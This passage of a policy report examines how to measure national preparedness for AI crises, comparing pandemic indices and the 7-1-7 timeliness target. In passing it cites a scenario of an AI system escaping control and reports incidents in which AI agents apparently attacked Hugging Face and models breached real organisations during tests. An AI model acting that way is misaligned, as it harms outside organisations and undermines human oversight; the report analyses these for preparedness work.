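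Some planned changes would bring British practice closer to the pilot's. The Cabinet Office is reviewing how it assesses risks, including whether to consider several scenarios for each one, and will start applying the lessons in 2027. In its response to the COVID-19 inquiry, the UK Government says the Cabinet Office has written a plan for each catastrophic risk, with indicative thresholds at which it would take over from the responsible department. An agreed threshold could save time in an AI crisis that affected several departments.

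### The US federal government in 2024

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines three scenarios: an AI system that escapes control after speeding up AI research, a foreign state that steals a powerful model, and a publicly released model that helps people make biological weapons. For each, it considers how the US government would find out, how the warning would reach senior officials, and what those officials could do.

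In two of the scenarios, employees of the AI company were among the first to see signs of danger. Federal rules at the time required developers to report the results of safety tests, but an engineer who noticed a dangerous ability outside a formal test had no duty to tell anyone in government. A junior official who heard about it might not know whom to contact, and a senior official might not understand why software that does AI research could threaten national security. The government would also have few options once someone had stolen or published a model.

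Wasil and colleagues recommended regular interviews with AI developers' staff, a hotline with trained experts, government auditors inside the companies, an AI emergency office and regular drills. They reached their conclusions by reading rules and reasoning about hypothetical crises, so they describe likely gaps rather than observed failures. The finding about not knowing whom to call depends less on the scenarios, because that would also be a problem in a much milder crisis.

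In January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order that had required the reports. States have partly filled the gap. Mengesha and colleagues note that California's frontier AI law has been in force since January 2026 and that New York's will apply from January 2027. Both require large developers to report serious safety incidents. They point out that such laws rely on the recipient being able to trace the cause and contain the damage. A report to a state office also does not ensure that a warning reaches the president's advisers.

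### Crisis exercises

Ratings record what people think would happen, whereas in an exercise officials act out their response to an invented crisis. They may discover that a phone number is out of date or that two agencies each expected the other to act.

In 2024, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency ran two exercises on AI security incidents with AI companies and other agencies. It drew on them for a playbook, published in January 2025, that explains how companies can voluntarily share information about such incidents. The playbook does not score the participants, so it is weak evidence of how well they would cope in a real incident.

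Britain's Exercise PEGASUS, which the Cabinet Office calls the largest pandemic exercise in UK history, gives an idea of what a national test involves. Over three main days, it brought together government departments, the devolved governments and local emergency planners. The initial findings fed into a pandemic strategy in March 2026, and the government aims to publish a full report in the winter. An AI exercise on this scale could check some of the pilot's guesses, such as whether officials could get a cloud company to shut down a system within hours.

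### Stated demand and slow harms

The main advantage of scenario tests over national scores is that they specify what a government is supposed to be ready for. A detailed scenario can even quantify the demand it would face. *The National Preparedness System* (Bea, 2005) lists the consequences that US planners projected for each crisis. The influenza pandemic would kill 87,000 people and put 300,000 in hospital. If hospitals could admit only 200,000 extra patients during the pandemic, the gap would be 100,000 patients.

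The AI pilot does not go this far. Its ratings treat cutting off one AI system and cutting off a thousand at once as the same capability. They also assume a generally competent government instead of measuring a real one. Mengesha and colleagues say that each country would need its own audit because, for example, computing power is easier to shut down in a country that hosts the data centres. Their method therefore identifies the capabilities a government would need, but leaves it to others to measure how far a given government has them.

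The ratings are also judgements about things no government has done. More raters would show where experts disagree, but would not reveal a mistaken assumption they all shared. Mengesha and colleagues ask raters to write down their reasons before scoring, so that others can challenge those reasons.

The method works poorly for slow harms. The team preferred scenarios with a clear trigger or tangible damage, because these make it clear when a crisis begins and where a government could step in. One scenario, "Winning the AGI Race", needed none of the 13 capabilities. The team suggests that its list may be incomplete, or that the problem may not call for an emergency response. Accumulative risk poses the same difficulty, because a government may never know when to act.

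Slow harms would be hard to rate, as the overload at Australia's Fair Work Commission shows. Raters would have to pick the stage at which a well-meaning government would know about the problem and agree to respond, which is difficult while the cause of the surge in filings is still in dispute. A trigger agreed in advance, such as the 20 per cent rise in filings suggested earlier, would give raters a definite point at which to judge each option, but a harm that kept the rise just below 20 per cent would never start the response.

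## Whether preparedness scores predict performance

A real crisis tests preparedness better than a scenario rating does. COVID-19 is the best available test of preparedness scores because it reached almost every country within months after a detailed ranking of pandemic preparedness was published. Like most national AI scores, that ranking combined many indicators into one number.

### The Global Health Security Index

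The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American nonprofit, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the Global Health Security Index in October 2019. According to NTI's *Inaugural Global Health Security Index Finds No Country Is Prepared for Epidemics* (2019), researchers answered 140 questions about each of 195 countries, using only public information. The questions covered prevention, detection and reporting, rapid response, the health system, compliance with international norms, and the "risk environment", which included political stability and public confidence in government.

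The average score was 40.2 out of 100, and even high-income countries averaged only 51.9. Fewer than 5 per cent of countries showed that they required a yearly test of their emergency operations centres.

The United States came first on the Global Health Security Index (GHSI) with 83.5, and Britain came second with 77.9. *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse* (Markovic, Salom and colleagues, 2022) notes that COVID-19 then cut American life expectancy by about two years. In April 2020, NTI's *The U.S. and COVID-19* replied to critics that first place had never meant the country was ready. The United States ranked 175th for access to healthcare and scored zero for public confidence in government. The reply is only partly convincing, because the index labelled every country that scored above 66.6 "most prepared".

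### Results across countries

Researchers usually test such an index with a correlation coefficient, *r*, which runs from −1 to 1. If preparation works, countries with higher scores should have fewer deaths, and *r* should be negative.

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, countries with higher preparedness scores tended to report more deaths. Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, found a correlation of 0.31 between a country's Global Health Security index score and its reported deaths per million. The correlation was 0.37 for the Joint External Evaluation, a voluntary review of a country's health defences under the World Health Organization (WHO). Neither score significantly predicted deaths when the analysis included the share of people aged 65 and over. Each extra percentage point in that share was associated with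 about 10 per cent more deaths.

Haider and colleagues also measured how many days the first 26 countries with imported cases took to confirm one. Better-rated countries were slightly faster (*r* = −0.32), but the number of infected travellers expected from China mattered much more. It accounted for 63 per cent of the variation in detection time, or 33 per cent with Nepal, an outlier, included. A country can't detect a case before one arrives, so the date of its first confirmed case is a poor measure of the quality of its surveillance.

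Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, followed 20 European countries for longer, and the correlation reversed:

| Date | Correlation between score and reported COVID-19 deaths per person |
|---|---|
| July 2020 | 0.52 |
| End of 2020 | None |
| July 2021 | −0.55 |
| End of 2021 | −0.71 |

Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Slovakia had some of the lowest death rates in July 2020 and some of the highest a year later. Anyone who looked only at deaths through the first summer would have concluded that preparation was useless or even harmful.

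These figures are imprecise because they cover only 20 countries. The approximate 95 per cent confidence interval for the July 2021 figure is −0.80 to −0.14. Goldschmidt also found that national income per person predicted excess deaths (deaths above the number expected in normal years) about as well as the index did (−0.71 against −0.69). Like the IMF's AI index, the index therefore added little to what income already predicted.

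Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues (2024), in *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, tried to correct for differences in how countries count deaths. They estimated that countries had reported 39 per cent of COVID-19 deaths worldwide by the end of 2021, but 75 per cent in the high-income region and 9 per cent in sub-Saharan Africa. The table shows how the death rate differed for a country with a 10 per cent higher score, after allowing for income:

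| Measure of deaths | 100 days after the first reported case | 300 days after |
|---|---|---|
| Reported deaths | 3% more | 9% more |
| Corrected for missing deaths | 7% fewer | 1% fewer |
| Also adjusted for age | 16% fewer | 10% fewer |

Only the 16 per cent figure is clearly different from zero, although the 10 per cent figure is borderline. The direction is what the index's makers expected, but the correction depends on a model's estimate of how many people really died. When Ledesma and colleagues used estimates of excess deaths from WHO or *The Economist* instead, they no longer found that better-rated countries had more complete death records. One member of the team works at NTI and another co-wrote the 2021 edition of the index, so they have an interest in the result.

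Other studies that made adjustments got less favourable results. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators, 2022) covered 177 countries up to September 2021 and found no association between either index and standardised rates of infection or of death among infected people. Countries where people trusted the government and one another had fewer infections. If trust was the cause, raising trust between people everywhere to at least Denmark's level might have prevented about 40 per cent of infections worldwide. However, trust may partly reflect other differences between countries.

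*Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) covers 59 countries up to 2024. Across the full sample, countries with higher preparedness scores tended to have fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. Among advanced economies alone, and among emerging economies alone, the link was not statistically significant in most years.

This can happen when two groups differ in both score and outcome. Suppose every advanced economy scores about 58 and has 5 per cent more deaths than normal, and every emerging economy scores about 47 and has 20 per cent more. A line drawn through all the countries slopes steeply downwards, although the score does not help predict which advanced economies will do better than others. Splitting the sample also makes real effects harder to detect, so Jang and colleagues' result does not prove that preparation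 had no effect among similar countries.

### Results across American states

American states make a useful comparison because they share a federal government and a national system for counting deaths. Boyce (2023), in *State-level public health preparedness indices as predictors of COVID-19 mortality outcomes*, tested two state indices over three periods of 2020. The National Health Security Preparedness Index combines 129 measures, and the index from Trust for America's Health, a nonprofit, uses ten. The table gives the difference in excess deaths per 100,000 people for each extra point on an index:

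| Period in 2020 | National Health Security Preparedness Index | Trust for America's Health |
|---|---|---|
| March to May | 21.1 more | 9.9 more |
| June to September | 18.5 fewer | 4.3 fewer |
| October to December | 16.8 fewer | 3.8 fewer |

The relationship changed direction after the spring, as it later did in Europe, but only the estimate of 18.5 fewer deaths is statistically significant, and it is imprecise (95 per cent confidence interval 2 to 35). Boyce concluded that the indices were a poor match for what happened and needed rethinking.

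*Validity of the National Health Security Preparedness Index* (Keim and Lovallo, 2021) found that the index did not predict states' excess deaths between March and August 2020. Better-rated states did worse in the spring but better in the summer, so these opposite effects may have cancelled out over the six months.

### Why the direction changed

A country with good laboratories and death records counts a larger share of its COVID-19 deaths. Suppose two countries each lose 1,000 people per million, and the better-prepared one counts 75 per cent of them while the other counts 9 per cent. They report 750 and 90 deaths per million, so the better-prepared country appears to have done about eight times worse. Later studies preferred excess deaths for this reason, although that measure also depends on registering deaths properly.

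Rich countries tend to have high preparedness scores and old populations, and COVID-19 was far more dangerous to the old. Markovic and colleagues compared 85 countries on a measure of how often infected people died rather than recovered. In simple comparisons, preparedness scores were more strongly linked to severe disease than any other factor they examined. When they considered the factors together, age was by far the most important, and the remaining effect of the scores was almost negligible.

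Timing probably explains much of the change during the pandemic. The virus reached well-connected places first, when doctors knew little about it. In the United States, the first wave was worst in the North-east and Midwest, where many states had above-average scores. Vietnam, with a middling score of about 49, mostly had fewer than ten cases a day until April 2021, but more than 13,000 a day by September. Its early success still helped, because people infected later could benefit from vaccines and better treatment.

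Political choices also affected performance, and a laboratory's rating in an index doesn't show whether leaders will use it. NTI later pointed out that South Korea and Thailand had capacities similar to America's and used them far more effectively. If performance is capacity multiplied by the share a government uses, a country with a capacity of 80 that uses 40 per cent performs at 32, while one with a capacity of 50 that uses 90 per cent performs at 45.

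This would explain why scores predict poorly, but not why the correlation changed direction, unless leaders in highly rated countries began to make better decisions. The evidence on leadership is also incomplete. In *Why Did the Best Prepared Country in the World Fare So Poorly*, Nuzzo and Ledesma (2023) say that nobody can fully explain the United States' failure without a full audit of its government's response.

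### Whether prediction is the right test

Stoto, Nelson and Kraemer (2023), in *Does it matter that standard preparedness indices did not predict COVID-19 outcomes?*, argue that critics have judged the indices by the wrong standard. They say that preparedness measures are meant to find gaps, such as a missing laboratory network, that a country has to fill before it can respond well. Filling these gaps does not guarantee a good response, because a government also needs competent leaders and public trust. But countries can hold one another to a promise to build laboratories, which they cannot do for good leadership.

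Stoto and colleagues also object to using deaths on a single date as the measure of success. Governments wanted to limit economic and social damage as well, and a policy that worked in one phase of the pandemic could fail in the next. Keim and Lovallo take the opposite view, that a health index with no proven link to health outcomes has limited practical use.

Stoto and colleagues are right that a list of gaps can be useful even if the overall score does not predict performance. A building without smoke alarms is worth fixing even if the number of alarms in a city does not predict its fire deaths, but only because other evidence shows that alarms save lives. Each item in a preparedness index needs similar evidence, or a government may spend money on gaps that make no difference. Vietnam's first year of the COVID-19 pandemic suggests that a country can do well for a time without some of the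 capacities that the index rewards.

The defence is weaker for a total score. Ranking countries by total score implies that the higher-ranked ones are likely to cope better, so it is fair to test whether the ranking predicts outcomes. Some parts of the index predict outcomes better than the total does. Jang and colleagues found that scores for early detection and the risk environment were significantly linked to lower excess deaths in 2021, while the other four categories added little. A health ministry can improve early detection, but the risk environment depends on the whole political system.

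By this reasoning, the World Internet Conference's list of missing AI safety arrangements needs less proof than a single national AI score would, but it still needs evidence that the arrangements reduce harm.

### Timing real outbreaks

Health officials can measure how fast a country acts instead of rating what it has. Under the *7-1-7 target*, proposed in 2021, they have seven days from an outbreak's emergence to detect it, one day from detection to notify the responsible public health authority, and seven days from notification to complete seven early response actions. These actions include investigating the outbreak, confirming its cause in a laboratory, treating patients safely, starting measures to protect the community, and setting up coordination.

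Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues (2023), in *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response*, applied it to 41 events in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda between 2018 and 2022. Emergence usually means the first patient's first symptoms, and for a disease that is always present it means a rise in cases above an agreed level. Detection is the date when anyone first records the event. The table gives the median number of days for each step:

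| Type of event | Events | Detection | Notification | Early response | Met all three targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viral haemorrhagic fevers | 11 | 6 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Vaccine-preventable diseases | 10 | 16 | 0 | 31 | 0 |
| Respiratory diseases | 6 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Food- and waterborne diseases | 5 | 1 | 0 | 17 | 0 |
| Diseases spread by insects and other carriers | 5 | 38 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Other | 4 | 2 | 2 | 7 | 1 |
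| All | 41 | 6 | 0 | 8 | 11 |

Only 27 per cent of events met all three targets, although 54 per cent met the target for detection, 71 per cent for notification and 49 per cent for early response. The results for each step are more useful than the total because they show where the delays were. Officials detected outbreaks from food and water within about a day but took more than two weeks to complete the early response. For diseases spread by carriers such as mosquitoes, the delay was in detection. Detection was most often delayed because health workers did not suspect the disease, and response because money and other resources were not available quickly.

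Thailand has used the 7-1-7 target on a much larger scale. *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response* (Watakulsin, Jitpeera and colleagues, 2026) assessed 1,435 events between January 2024 and June 2025. Half met all three targets, but none of the events in hotels did. For the most dangerous diseases, which Thai law requires officials to report within three hours, notification was on time in 95 per cent of events and response in 99 per cent, but detection in only 71 per cent.

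An earlier Thai pilot shows how measuring a delay can help officials fix its cause. Officials traced the late detection of a diarrhoea outbreak in a camp to charity staff using the wrong channel to contact the local health service. The authorities then introduced a protocol for sharing data.

The difference between Thailand's 50 per cent and the five countries' 27 per cent may reflect the choice of events rather than better performance by Thailand. The five countries chose serious events that represented their main risks and had known dates, whereas Thailand assessed every event that met its national criteria, and many of those were probably smaller.

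The 7-1-7 target avoids several weaknesses of scores. It measures what officials did, in days, and every country can improve at once. Ordinary outbreaks are also frequent enough that researchers can get results without waiting for a pandemic. But officials can complete the early actions on time and still fail to control the outbreak. Neither Bochner and colleagues nor Watakulsin and colleagues tested whether faster responses led to fewer deaths, so researchers still need to check the target as they checked the index.

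### Timing the AI incidents of 2026

The same clock can be applied to AI incidents, with some changes. Notification could mean telling the affected organisation or a public authority, and the early response could include stopping the system, finding the cause and warning others at risk. No authority has set such targets for AI, so the disease targets serve here only as a yardstick. In the table, "unknown" means that there is no established date to use:

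| Incident | Emergence | Detection | Notification | Early response complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme | 18 June | Unknown | 10 September, to the Australian government | Unknown |
| Attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models | 11 July | By 16 July | Unknown for authorities; public on 16 July | Unknown |
| Breaches during Anthropic's security tests | April, exact day unknown | Unknown | Unknown for those affected; public on 30 July | Unknown |

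The Australian government learned of the Medicare incident 84 days after it happened. The 7-1-7 target allows eight days for detection and notification together, so detection, notification or both were far too slow. If someone noticed the access within a week, notification took at least 77 days, and a legal duty to report might have helped. If nobody noticed until 9 September, notification was on time and the remedy is better monitoring.

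Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, five days after it began, so detection met the seven-day target. According to OpenAI's August report, the company found on 20 July that its AI agents had probably carried out the attack, and moved to contain them. Hugging Face therefore knew about the attack at least four days before OpenAI, which could stop the agents, learned that they were probably responsible. Measuring only the time to first detection would leave out this delay. For AI incidents, it may be worth separately recording when the developer learns that its system is involved.

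Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. The public learned of the earliest breach between 91 and 120 days after it happened, though Anthropic may have told the organisations earlier.

Three incidents are too few to show how fast AI companies usually respond, and these three may not be typical because they all became public. A regulator could collect better evidence by requiring every incident report to give the dates of emergence, detection, notification and containment.

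### Undetected harms and slow harms

Timeliness can be measured only for events that someone detects. Suppose two countries each have ten outbreaks. The first detects all ten, six on time, and the second detects five, four on time. The second country scores higher, at 80 per cent against 60 per cent, although it missed half its outbreaks. Leaving out events with unknown dates has a similar effect, because countries that keep poor records may also detect outbreaks late. A regulator could partly check for missed events by staging harmless incidents, such as an unauthorised test login, and counting how many the operator notices.

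Thailand's study left out injuries, disasters, and occupational and environmental diseases. Slow harms often have no starting date. If doctors gradually lose a skill because they rely on AI, most hospitals would have to start measuring that skill to see the decline.

Where officials already count something, they can use the rule for diseases that are always present and start timing their response when the count passes an agreed level. If the Fair Work Commission had set a threshold of 36,000 matters a year, 20 per cent above its level before 2023, timing would have started by the end of June 2025, when the yearly total had passed 44,000. The commission's guidance on AI took effect on 20 October 2026, nearly 16 months later. With a threshold of 45,000, 50 per cent above the pre-2023 level, timing would have started around May 2026, and the same response would have taken about five months.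 The commission would need to choose the threshold before filings rose, because afterwards it could pick one that made its response look fast.
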